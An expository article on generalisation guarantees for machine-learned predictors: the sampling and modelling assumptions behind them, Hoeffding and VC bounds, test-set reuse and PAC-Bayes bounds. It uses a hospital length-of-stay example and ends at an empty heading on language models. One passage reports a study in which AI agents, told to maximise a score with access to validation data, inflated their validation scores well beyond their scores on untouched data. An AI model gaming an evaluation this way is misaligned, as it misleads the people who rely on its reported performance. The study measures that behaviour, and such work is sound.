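# How guarantees for machine-learned predictions depend on their modelling assumptions

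## What does a guarantee about a learned predictor promise?

A machine-learning algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes and returns a function that predicts the outcome of a new case from its description. Mathematicians have proved many theorems, called guarantees, about how well such functions perform on cases outside the examples. Some guarantees limit how often the function errs. Others concern how often an interval contains the true value, or how the function's losses compare with those of the best alternative. Nearly all guarantees have conditions, most often on where the data come from, and those conditions are frequently false in practice.

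Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records of past patients. Each record lists what the staff knew on the day of admission (age, diagnosis, blood results, ward) and how many days the patient stayed. To plan its beds, the hospital wants to forecast how many days each new patient will stay, and whether the stay will exceed a week. Zepeda-Lugo, Insfran-Rivarola and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models for ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, reviewed 33 studies of this problem in intensive care, 19 of which predicted whether a stay would be long, often using seven days as the cutoff. In real records, stays can differ widely between wards and the same patient can appear more than once. Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used 81,371 admissions to an Italian hospital, where the median stay was 2 days in surgery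 and 22 in rehabilitation, and the average patient appeared 1.55 times.

### The basic terms

We write x for what the hospital knows at admission and y for the outcome. A *predictor* is a function h that maps x to a prediction h(x). A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction was. For the number of days, we can use the absolute error |y − h(x)|, so a forecast of five days for a patient who stays nine has a loss of 4. For the question about the week, the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

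Now suppose that a probability distribution P produces the pairs (x, y). It covers both which patients arrive and how long patients with a given record stay, since two people with identical records may go home on different days. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss on a new case from P:

R(h) = E[loss(h(X), Y)].

For the yes-or-no question, this is the probability of a wrong answer. The hospital cannot compute this probability because it does not know P, but it can compute the *training error*, the average loss on the n records it used for learning. The difference between the two is the *generalisation gap*.

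A learning algorithm does not search through every conceivable function. It chooses from a *hypothesis class* H, such as all weighted sums of the inputs, or all the functions that a given neural network can compute as its internal weights vary. A *statistical model* is a different kind of object, a set of probability distributions, one of which supposedly produced the data. The hospital might assume, for instance, that

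log Y = a + b·x + ε,

where ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and the same standard deviation σ for every patient. Each choice of a, b and σ gives one distribution of stays. If the true distribution is not among them, the statistical model is *misspecified*. The same formula a + b·x can also serve as a mere hypothesis class, with no claim that stays really arise in this way, and much of what follows turns on which use the hospital makes of it.

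The remaining assumption concerns how cases relate to one another. Cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) if each is drawn separately from the same P, so that the probability of a sequence is the product P(z₁)P(z₂)…P(zₙ), with z = (x, y). In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption of the "uniformity of nature". A weaker condition is that cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability stays the same when their order changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give an example in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, adapted here to two patients. The probability is 1/8 that both stay beyond a week, 1/8 that neither does, 3/8 that only the first does, and 3/8 that only the second does. Swapping the patients doesn't change these probabilities, so the pair is exchangeable.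 But the two are not independent, because each has a 1/2 chance of a long stay, which falls to 1/4 if the other is known to have stayed long.

In longer sequences, exchangeability usually comes from something unknown that all the cases share. For example, hospital stays over a winter may be i.i.d. given the severity of that winter's influenza, but while the severity is unknown, a run of long stays makes the next long stay more likely. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) restates, every infinite exchangeable sequence has this structure, with all the cases drawn independently from a single randomly chosen distribution. A steady trend towards earlier discharge breaks exchangeability. Readmissions also break it, though less visibly, because two records in the archive may belong to the same person, while a first-time patient has no record there. Shuffling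 the archive does not remove that difference. Nicora and colleagues guarded against this problem in their evaluation by keeping all of a patient's admissions together in either the training data or the test data.

### Generalisation, validity and reliability in use

A guarantee for a predictor can mean any of three things. The first is *generalisation*, which means that the training error is close to the risk. Both can be high, so a bad predictor can meet this guarantee. For example, if 40 per cent of patients stay longer than a week and a hospital predicts that nobody will, it is wrong on about 40 per cent of past records and about 40 per cent of future patients from the same distribution, so the generalisation gap is close to zero.

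*Validity* means that stated uncertainties are right at the stated rate. For an interval C(x) the property is coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

with α = 0.1 for intervals that should contain nine stays in ten. For probabilities the property is calibration: among patients with a forecast of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent do stay beyond the week. Validity too is compatible with useless predictions. A forecast of 40 per cent for every patient is perfectly calibrated in the hospital just described. Nor does coverage on average protect each group of patients. If half of the patients are surgical and the intervals contain 99 per cent of their stays, the intervals can miss 19 per cent of everyone else's and still reach 90 per cent overall.

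*Reliability in use* means that the predictor does well on the cases it will actually meet. This is what the hospital wants, and it is the hardest of the three to prove anything about. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how it can fail in *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection*. They trained a predictor of stays over four days on 536 lung-surgery patients in Shanghai. They scored it by the probability that it gives a random long-stay patient a higher forecast than a random short-stay one, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.714 on held-back patients from the same years and 0.719 on 184 patients from the following year, but 0.62 on 626 patients in Seoul.

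The calibration slope, which is 1 for well-scaled forecasts and below 1 when they are too extreme, fell from 1.11 in the later Shanghai group to 0.57 in Seoul. Surgeons removed a whole lobe of the lung in 13 per cent of the operations in the training data and 53 per cent of those in the Korean data, though the study does not establish that this difference caused the decline. Most published studies could not have detected such a failure. Of the 33 studies that Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues reviewed, only three tested their predictors on independent data from other institutions or populations, and few reported calibration.

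### The form of a guarantee

Almost every guarantee about a learned predictor has the form "if assumption A holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the predictor has property G". For example, the hospital trains a predictor on 8,000 of its records, sets aside the other 2,000, and then counts the predictor's wrong answers to the yes-or-no question on those 2,000. Assumption A is that the 2,000 records are i.i.d. draws from P and that nobody used them in choosing the predictor. Property G is that the error rate on them is within about 3 percentage points of the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, then gives G with probability at least 95 per cent for any predictor.

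If A is false, the theorem is still true, but the hospital can no longer use it to conclude G. G may still be true, with the error rate close to the risk, and the predictor may still be excellent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman has remarked that "guarantee" is another word for assumption. In his view, someone who boasts that his method has a guarantee and a rival's has none is really saying that he has made an assumption and the rival has not. A commenter found this too glib, replying that to call a method unguaranteed is to say that nobody has identified assumptions under which it works, and that there may be none. Gelman accepted the clarification, saying that guarantees are not empty but that people should remember they come from assumptions. He had discussed the question earlier in *progress bayesian methods have moved from plaything to practical tool* (2012), where Elias Barenboim proposed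 that an assurance that a result must hold if the assumptions are correct should count as a guarantee. Gelman answered that Bayesian methods have plenty of guarantees in this sense.

Another commenter made a better objection, that guarantees can differ without depending on any assumption about the data. Consider two algorithms that sort n records into clusters of similar patients. One takes at most n² steps and keeps the clustering objective within 1.5 times its minimum. The other takes at most n log n steps and keeps the objective within 3 times its minimum. For 10,000 records, these limits are 100 million steps and roughly 130,000 steps. Both guarantees would hold even if the records were forged. Gelman granted the point and confined his remark to guarantees about the accuracy of estimates and predictions.

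That restriction seems right. The clustering guarantee concerns only the records in hand, whereas a bound on the error for the next patient needs some link between that patient and the earlier ones, which A supplies. The one qualification is that some theorems need no such link. They compare a forecaster's total loss with that of a fixed set of rival forecasters, for any sequence of outcomes, but they do not bound the loss itself.

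### What the probability ranges over

The "95 per cent" in the example of the locked-away records refers to repeated samples, not to the probability that the predictor is good. If the hospital collected 2,000 fresh records over and over, the error rate would be within 3 points of the risk in at least 95 per cent of the collections. But the hospital has only one collection, and it may be one of the misleading ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, stress that guarantees of this kind hold only before the sampling. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, adds that it takes a further step of reasoning to get from such a guarantee to the belief that this predictor, with this observed error, probably has a low risk.

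Risk is a probability over new cases, with the predictor held fixed. Coverage guarantees often combine this kind of probability with one over samples. In conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of an interval from the errors on a held-back calibration sample, the promised 90 per cent coverage is an average over both the calibration sample and the new patient. With any one calibration sample, coverage is somewhat above or below 90 per cent. The formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues derive for i.i.d. data gives this coverage a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration records and 0.7 with 2,000. The computer scientist Ben Recht has objected to averaging over both, and *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?* is a reply to him.

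Bayesian probabilities are degrees of belief. The hospital starts with a prior, a distribution of belief over the members of its statistical model, and updates it on the 10,000 records. It can then state the probability that this patient will stay beyond a week given those records, without appealing to imagined repetitions. This probability depends on the prior and the statistical model. If those are wrong, the calculation does not guarantee that 30 per cent of the patients given a 30 per cent probability will stay beyond a week.

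### Three ways for the assumptions to be wrong

The sampling assumption may be false because future patients differ from past ones, or because past patients are not independent of each other. The move from Shanghai to Seoul is a clear example. Researchers disagree about how often i.i.d. sampling is a fair description. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald, who says it "may actually be quite realistic in some situations", and notes that Glenn Shafer is more sceptical.

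The statistical model may not include the true distribution, even when the sampling is flawless. In the Italian data, the middle half of stays ran from 2 to 3 days on surgical wards and from 3 to 12 days on general wards. If the logarithms of stays are normally distributed within each kind of ward, those ranges imply standard deviations of about 0.30 and 1.03. Suppose half the patients come from each kind of ward, the ward is the only input, and the hospital fits the formula above, with its single σ. The fitted σ will be about 0.76. The "90 per cent" intervals will then contain practically every surgical stay but only 77 per cent of the others. Overall coverage will be 89 per cent, so checking that figure alone would not reveal the problem.

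Or the hypothesis class may contain no good predictor. Imagine a ward where a quarter of the patients arrive with a low temperature and a quarter with a high one, where all of these stay beyond a week, and where everyone else leaves sooner. If H contains only rules of the form "long stay if the temperature exceeds t", the best of them catches the feverish patients, misses the cold ones and has a risk of 0.25. Write ĥ for the rule that the algorithm learns and h* for the best rule in H. Then

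R(ĥ) = R(h*) + [R(ĥ) − R(h*)].

More records shrink the bracketed term, called the estimation error, but do not change R(h*), the approximation error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, therefore call the justification of many standard algorithms model-relative, meaning that it takes the choice of H as given.

A guarantee can hold under one of these failures but not another. Wasserman (2015), in *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, proves a bound for the lasso, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs under a cap on the total size of the weights. With high probability, its risk exceeds that of the best weighted sum under the same cap by at most an amount that shrinks like √(log d / n), for d inputs and n records. The proof does not require stays to depend linearly on the inputs. Wasserman calls this use of a formula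 weak modelling, because the formula helps to build the method but need not be assumed true. He labels the result assumption-free, although the proof still needs i.i.d. records. If no weighted sum under the cap predicts well, the bound still holds but is of little use, because it only compares the lasso with a poor predictor.

Conformal intervals likewise keep their coverage when the predictor is poor or the statistical model is false, though they become wider, but they need exchangeability. A correct statistical model can keep its coverage even when exchangeability fails. Suppose the hospital with the two kinds of ward calibrates conformal intervals to 90 per cent coverage on the mixed records, using one constant width on the logarithmic scale. If next year's patients all go to the general wards, coverage drops to about 80 per cent. A statistical model with a separate σ for each kind of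 ward would still give 90 per cent.

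## How is a generalisation bound derived, and what must be true for it to hold?

A generalisation bound limits how far a predictor's training error can lie from its risk. It is easy to prove for a rule that someone wrote down before seeing the records, but harder for one that an algorithm picked because it did well on them, since the proof must allow for the possibility that part of that success was luck. Suppose a million rules for predicting stays of over a week are no better than coin tosses and err independently of one another. On 10,000 records, a rule chosen in advance will usually have a training error between 49 and 51 per cent. The luckiest of the million will have a training error of about 47.6 per cent, although its risk is still 50 per cent.

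### One rule

Take a single rule h and fix it before looking at the n records. Let Zᵢ be 1 if h is wrong about record i and 0 if it is right, so that the training error, written R̂(h), is the average of the Zᵢ. We want to know how likely it is that R̂(h) falls below the risk R(h) by ε or more. Markov's inequality states that a positive quantity with mean m reaches the value a with probability at most m/a. Applied to an exponential of the total shortfall, it gives, for any s > 0,

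P(R(h) − R̂(h) ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−snε) · E[e^(s(R(h) − Z₁)) · … · e^(s(R(h) − Zₙ))].

The next line is the one that uses i.i.d. sampling:

E[e^(s(R(h) − Z₁)) · … · e^(s(R(h) − Zₙ))] = E[e^(s(R(h) − Z₁))] · … · E[e^(s(R(h) − Zₙ))] ≤ e^(ns²/8).

The equality needs the records to be independent. The inequality needs them to come from the same distribution as future patients, so that every Zᵢ has mean R(h). A lemma of Hoeffding's then limits each factor to e^(s²/8). Choosing s = 4ε turns the whole bound into e^(−2nε²). The same argument works in the other direction, and together they give Hoeffding's inequality:

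P(|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 10,000 records and a failure probability of 5 per cent, ε is 1.4 percentage points. If the archive listed each of 5,000 patients twice, the equality would fail, and the formula would be correct only with n = 5,000.

### A million rules

To get from one rule to many, Princeton University's *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is true however the events depend on each other. For a finite class H with |H| rules,

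P(some h in H has |R(h) − R̂(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2|H|e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n)).

With a million rules, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 17.5 and ε is 0.0296. With probability at least 95 per cent, all million training errors are therefore within about 3 percentage points of their corresponding risks. This simultaneous closeness is called *uniform convergence*. The number of rules enters the bound only through its logarithm, so a billion rules would widen the margin only to 3.5 points. According to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), Bagnall and Stewart produced a computer-checked proof of the result in the proof assistant Rocq in 2019 and used the result to certify small neural networks.

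Now let the algorithm pick the rule ĥ with the fewest training errors, a method known as *empirical risk minimisation*, and let h* be the rule in H with the lowest risk. If uniform convergence holds, then

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ R̂(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because no rule in the class makes fewer training errors than ĥ. The true error rate of ĥ is therefore within about 6 percentage points of that of the best rule in the class.

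Besides i.i.d. records, the derivation requires a class of rules that the hospital fixed before seeing those records. Otherwise the hospital could write a rule that fits all 10,000 records perfectly and treat it as the entire class. With |H| = 1, the formula would then give a risk bound of 1.4 per cent. Sterkenburg discusses a version of this trick, which philosophers call the subfamily problem. He answers that the guarantee concerns choices made before sampling, so it does not cover a class built afterwards.

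The loss must also have a known upper limit. For yes-or-no questions, the limit is 1. If a hospital predicts length of stay in days and caps every error at 100 days, it must multiply ε by 100. The margin for a million predictors then becomes 3 days, which is longer than many stays.

### When even the best rule is poor

If the best of the million rules is wrong about 30 per cent of patients, the theorem guarantees that the chosen rule will be wrong about at most 36 per cent. This guarantee is nearly useless in the hospital where 40 per cent of patients stay longer than a week, because predicting that nobody will stay that long is only 4 points worse than the bound.

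The estimation error is at most 6 points, and a million records would reduce that limit to 0.6. The approximation error is 30 per cent. Only a change of class could reduce it, and perhaps not by much, because it includes the randomness in how long patients with identical records stay. The hospital would at least find out that the class is bad, because under uniform convergence the training error of the chosen rule must lie between 27 and 33 per cent. Minimising training error will probably show when a class is bad, and Sterkenburg treats this as a second justification for the method, separate from the promise of a near-best rule.

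The picture changes if some rule in the class is perfect. Theorists call this the *realisable* setting, and they call learning without that assumption *agnostic*. A rule with a risk above ε gets all n records right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule without training errors has a risk of at most

ln(|H|/δ) / n.

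For the hospital, this bound is 0.17 per cent, whereas the agnostic bound allowed 6 percentage points above the best rule. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 1 percentage point, the hospital would need about 1,700 records in the realisable setting and about 350,000 in the agnostic one.

Sterkenburg calls realisability a very strong assumption, though it is standard in the branch of the theory that began with Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The calculation just given applies to any rule that makes no training errors, whether or not a perfect rule exists. Realisability only ensures in advance that the algorithm will find a rule with no training errors. If a hospital's best rule misclassifies 30 per cent of patients, almost certainly none of its million rules would fit the training data perfectly, so the hospital would not be misled into trusting one.

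### Infinite classes

Most classes of rules used in practice are infinite. The rule "long stay if the temperature exceeds t" has a version for every number t, so the union bound would add up infinitely many terms. But many of these versions give the same answers on all n records. If all the temperatures differ, moving t from the bottom of the scale to the top produces only n + 1 different sets of answers, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis realised around 1970 that a bound can count these sets of answers instead of the rules.

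Their proof imagines a second sample of n patients from the same distribution. If a rule's training error is far from its risk, it is probably also far from the rule's error on the second sample, so we can bound the difference between the samples instead. Let Π(2n) be the largest number of different sets of answers that the class can give on 2n patients. The union bound now has finitely many terms, and the result is

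P(some h in H has |R(h) − R̂(h)| > ε) ≤ 4Π(2n)e^(−nε²/8).

For the temperature rules and 10,000 records, Π(2n) is 20,001 and the margin is about 11 points. The temperature rules are a very limited class, but their margin is wider than the 3 points for a million rules because the proof uses loose constants.

Whether the bound shrinks with more records depends on how fast Π grows. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number of patients whom its rules can label in every possible way. Temperature thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can give either answer for one patient, but cannot predict a long stay for the cooler of two patients and a short stay for the warmer. Rules of the form "long stay unless the temperature is between a and b" have dimension 2, and straight lines dividing a plane of two inputs have dimension 3. If the dimension is a finite number d, Π(n) grows roughly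 like nᵈ at most, so the exponential term eventually outweighs it and the bound shrinks. If the dimension is infinite, Π(n) is 2ⁿ for every n and the bound never becomes useful.

No proof can extend the bound to a class with infinite VC dimension. For some set of 20,000 patients, such a class contains a rule for every possible labelling, so the records of half of them don't rule out any labelling of the other half. The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory* states that a class has uniform convergence for every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and that the same condition determines whether some algorithm is guaranteed to find a near-best rule in the class. The number of adjustable parameters is a poor substitute for the VC dimension. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension.

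In the agnostic setting, a learner needs a number of records proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² to come within ε of the best rule. Earlier bounds had an extra logarithm, which Michel Talagrand's 1994 methods removed, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) notes that minimising training error achieves this optimum. In the realisable setting, the optimum is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, but minimising training error can require more records by a logarithmic factor, according to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025).

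Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, settled what happens between the two settings. Write L* for the risk of the best rule in the class. Their learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a risk of at most

L* + C · [√(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n],

where C is a constant. Apart from the constant, no learner can improve on this for every class and distribution. The formula shows exactly what a wrong hypothesis class costs. The hospital pays L* itself, permanently, and it also learns more slowly, because the square root vanishes only when L* is zero. For example, let (d + log(1/δ))/n be 0.001 and ignore C. The expression in square brackets is then 0.1 points if the class contains a perfect rule, 0.4 points if the best rule has a risk of 1 per cent, and 1.8 points if it has a risk of 30 per cent. The guarantee remains true throughout. It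 is a result about rates, however, and the hospital could not use it to calculate a margin: the proof has C = 700 million, so the bound exceeds 1 until there are more than a billion records.

### Choosing between classes, and Occam's razor

A small class gives a narrow margin but may contain no good rule. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's method of *structural risk minimisation* uses the data to help choose the class. Suppose the hospital lists two classes in advance, one of 1,000 rules and one of a million, and allots half of the failure probability δ to each. With 10,000 records, the margins are 2.4 and 3.0 points. The algorithm then picks the rule with the smallest sum of training error and margin, so a rule from the larger class must have a training error about 0.6 points lower than the best rule in the smaller class. With only 500 records, the difference must be 2.9 points. Rules from richer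 classes therefore become easier to select as records accumulate. The list of classes can be infinite, as long as the shares of δ add up to no more than δ.

On the ward where both feverish and cold patients stay long, the best single temperature threshold has a risk of 25 per cent, while a rule with two cut-offs has a risk of zero. Structural risk minimisation would switch to two cut-offs once the margins were narrow enough for the difference in training error to decide the choice.

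Sterkenburg argues that these theorems support a limited version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simplicity. In his means-ends argument, anyone who wants a guarantee of finding a near-best rule must use a class of finite VC dimension, and a lower dimension gives a stronger guarantee. They therefore have a reason to express what they know about the subject as a simple class, as far as they can. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple.

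Simplicity here is a property of the class, not of the individual rules. A thousand complicated rules get the same bound as a thousand one-line rules, a point that Sterkenburg finds already in a 1978 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The advice to choose a simple class also has a limit, because the simplest class contains only one rule and leaves nothing to learn. And the advice is of little help with large neural networks, whose classes are so rich that these bounds become vacuous, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note.

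The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that such theorems help only if "by good fortune" a rule in a small class, chosen beforehand, fits the data, and that they give no guidance in choosing the class. Sterkenburg concedes this, which is why he describes the justification as model-relative. For structural risk minimisation he has a further reply, which he calls luckiness. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, and δ = 0.05 split equally among them, the margin is 56 per cent of the margin for minimising training error over the largest class if the best rule is in the 25th class. If the best rule appears only in the 100th, the margin is 2 per cent wider than for the largest class alone. The hospital therefore risks very little for a potentially large gain. If it is unlucky, a high training error or a choice from far down the list will probably reveal this.

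This seems a good reason to rank classes before seeing the data, but it gives no reason to prefer one order over another. A hospital that ranked astrological rules first would have equally valid bounds. Recognising that those rules are unlikely to predict well requires knowledge about patients, which the theorems do not provide.

### A held-out test set

The hospital can avoid reasoning about classes altogether by locking some records away, as in the earlier example. Those records have no influence on the finished predictor, so Hoeffding's inequality for one rule applies, with

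ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

For 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, whether the rule is a temperature threshold, a large neural network or a doctor's judgement. The bound no longer depends on an assumption about the class of rules, but its proof still requires i.i.d. sampling, so the test records must be independent draws from the distribution of future patients. The margin also allows for the worst case, a risk near 50 per cent. For a rule that is wrong about 5 per cent of the time, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.4 points.

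By this formula, 2,000 test records give about the same margin as 10,000 training records did for a million rules. Bounds on classes are still useful, because a test happens only after training and measures only the finished rule. The hospital cannot use it to decide how many records to collect beforehand, or to determine how close the rule is to the best in its class.

### Using the test set again

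If the hospital tests k predictors that were all fixed before it saw any results, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ). For 100 predictors and 1,000 records, the margin grows from 4.3 to 6.4 points. In practice, developers look at a score, adjust the predictor and test again. The new predictor then depends on the test records, so k must also include the predictors the hospital would have tested if the scores had been different.

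Suppose that after each test the hospital learns only whether the predictor beat the previous best. After 100 tests there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final predictor. Replacing k with 2¹⁰⁰ gives a margin of 19 points. In general, an error of order √(log k / n) grows to √(k/n), and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points out that some sequences of adaptive choices do produce errors that large.

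One remedy is to use a fresh test set for each predictor, but this requires many more records. The formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a total of about 166,000 records for measuring 100 successive predictors to within 5 points, compared with 1,660 for a single shared set if the hospital had fixed all the predictors in advance. Another remedy is to restrict what developers learn from the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that lets them check many adaptively chosen predictors against the same records while provably avoiding overfitting.

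In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a simple restriction on AI agents that develop predictors by themselves. An agent could submit up to 50 predictors and learned only whether each was the best so far, and the process stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place seven improvements among 50 submissions, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 yes-or-no answers. With 5,000 records, the margin grows from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. The agents did at least as well with these one-bit answers as with full scores. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, at 38 of 102 checkpoints their validation score was more than 10 per cent better than their score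 on untouched data.

Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less harm than the worst case would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants repeatedly saw their scores on one test set and a second set decided the final ranking, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 neural networks to measure what happens when developers choose training settings by their test scores. This inflated scores on all five benchmarks, but usually by little compared with other sources of noise, and it hardly changed the rankings. However, their design favoured a small effect, because each run drew 30 settings at random without regard to earlier scores, so only the logarithmic penalty for choices fixed in advance applied.

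One explanation for the good record is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which limits what they learn about the test records. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has several criteria that users may weight as they like, because many more submissions can then be the best under some weighting. For a fixed number of criteria, a test set whose size grows like log k is enough to track the best scores among k submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order log k, the test set must grow like √k. It is not yet known how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

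## Do the bounds say anything about large neural networks?

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights. If a network has 1.6 million weights of 32 bits each, its hypothesis class could contain up to 2 to the power of 51 million functions. If it trains on 50,000 images, the formula for finite classes gives a margin of 19, which means that the error rate on new images lies within 1,900 percentage points of the training error. Researchers call such a bound *vacuous* because it is true but rules out no possible error rate.

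Counting sets of answers, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did, does not help either if the network can produce every labelling of the cases.

### Networks that fit random labels

Perhaps training only ever reaches a small part of this enormous class, and that part is simple enough for a useful bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 images for training. A network with about 1.6 million weights reached a training error of zero and a test error of 14 per cent. They then gave every training image a random label and retrained the network. The training error was still zero, but the test error was 90 per cent, the same as for guessing. For the network trained on the true labels, two standard methods of reducing overfitting lowered the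 test error only from 14 to 11 per cent.

With random labels, the generalisation gap is 90 points. The bounds of the previous section hold for every distribution, including one with random labels, so their margin must be about 90 points or more in that case. The margin depends only on the class and the number of records, so it is just as large for the true labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that restricting the class to functions that training can reach does not change this, because training reached the functions that fit random labels.

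They call the underlying phenomenon *benign interpolation*, in which a predictor fits its training data perfectly and still does well on new cases. If 10 per cent of all labels are wrong at random, such a predictor has a training error of zero and a risk of at least 10 per cent, so its gap is at least 10 points however large the sample. They conclude that any bound on the gap would be vacuous. That seems slightly too strong, since a guarantee that the gap is at most 12 points would still be informative. But no margin that shrinks to zero as the sample grows can be correct for such a predictor.

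### Good predictions without uniform convergence

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a learner that generalises well although uniform convergence fails even for the few predictors the learner produces. Their idea also applies to the hospital example. Suppose each record contains one indicator of a long stay and thousands of irrelevant measurements that vary randomly around zero. The learner adds the training records for long stays, subtracts those for short stays, and uses the totals as weights.

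We can choose the scales so that the genuine indicator contributes 4 points towards the right answer for every patient. The irrelevant measurements add about 32 points for a training patient, because the weights contain that patient's own measurements, and roughly nothing for a new patient. The totals are about 36 for a training patient and 4 for a new one. Both are positive, so the predictor is right about the training patients and nearly all new ones.

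Reversing the sign of every irrelevant measurement in the archive gives a mirrored archive that was exactly as likely to arise as the real one. The predictor is wrong about every patient in the mirrored archive, since 4 − 32 = −28. Uniform convergence requires each predictor's error on every typical archive to be within the margin of its risk. Here a predictor with almost no risk has an error of 100 per cent on a typical archive, so the margin must be nearly 100 points. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network that they trained to separate two concentric spheres.

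### A bound that depends on the chosen predictor

The bounds so far treat all members of a class alike. Another kind gives each predictor its own margin. Before seeing the data, assign every predictor h in a finite or countable class a weight P(h), called its prior, such that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

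The n records must again be i.i.d., and Δ is the range of the loss, which is 1 for yes-or-no questions. The term ln(1/P(h)) makes the margin wider for predictors with less prior weight. The proof again uses the union bound, but it divides the failure probability δ in proportion to the prior weights. Each predictor h gets a share P(h)·δ, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin for that share. If a million rules have equal weights, the margin for 10,000 records is about 3 points, as before.

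For a neural network, researchers usually derive the weights from a code fixed in advance. A predictor whose description takes C bits gets a weight of roughly 2 to the power of −C, so each bit adds 0.69 to the price. Apart from small terms, the margin for a yes-or-no question is

0.59 · √(C/n).

It falls below 10 points only if the description uses less than one bit for every 35 records. The number of weights in the network matters only insofar as it affects the length of the description.

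The proof requires only one thing of the prior, that it is independent of the data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the prior need not be true or match the training algorithm's preferences. Suppose two hospitals learn the same rule from the same 10,000 records. One gave the rule a prior weight of 1 in 1,000 and gets a margin of 2.2 points. The other gave it a weight of 2 to the power of −10,000 and gets a margin of 59 points. Both bounds are correct, but the second hospital learns almost nothing from its bound. A bad prior therefore loosens the bound, whereas a false sampling assumption makes the theorem inapplicable.

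Unlike capacity bounds, the description-length bound can distinguish a network fitted to true labels from one fitted to random labels. A network that fits 50,000 random labels in ten categories encodes those labels, and no code fixed in advance can describe them in fewer than about 166,000 bits on average. At that length the margin is 107 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A much shorter description may exist for the true labels. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights.

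The choice of prior matters just as much when people leave a network unchanged and search for a good prompt, the text that instructs it. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous because there are so many possible prompts. For example, if all prompts have equal weight, a 100-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 1,561 bits, which gives a margin of 104 points with 500 test questions. A prior that favours ordinary English and uses 3 bits per word would reduce the margin to 46 points if the best prompt is ordinary English.

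PAC-Bayes bounds, which date from the 1990s, extend the idea to a predictor that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the relative entropy KL(Q‖P), which measures how much Q differs from the prior P. The relative entropy can be much smaller when many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, because Q can spread over them instead of specifying one exactly. Dziugaite and Roy used this in 2017 to compute a non-vacuous bound for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. According to Wilson, the bound was vacuous for noisy labels.

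### Bounds for language models

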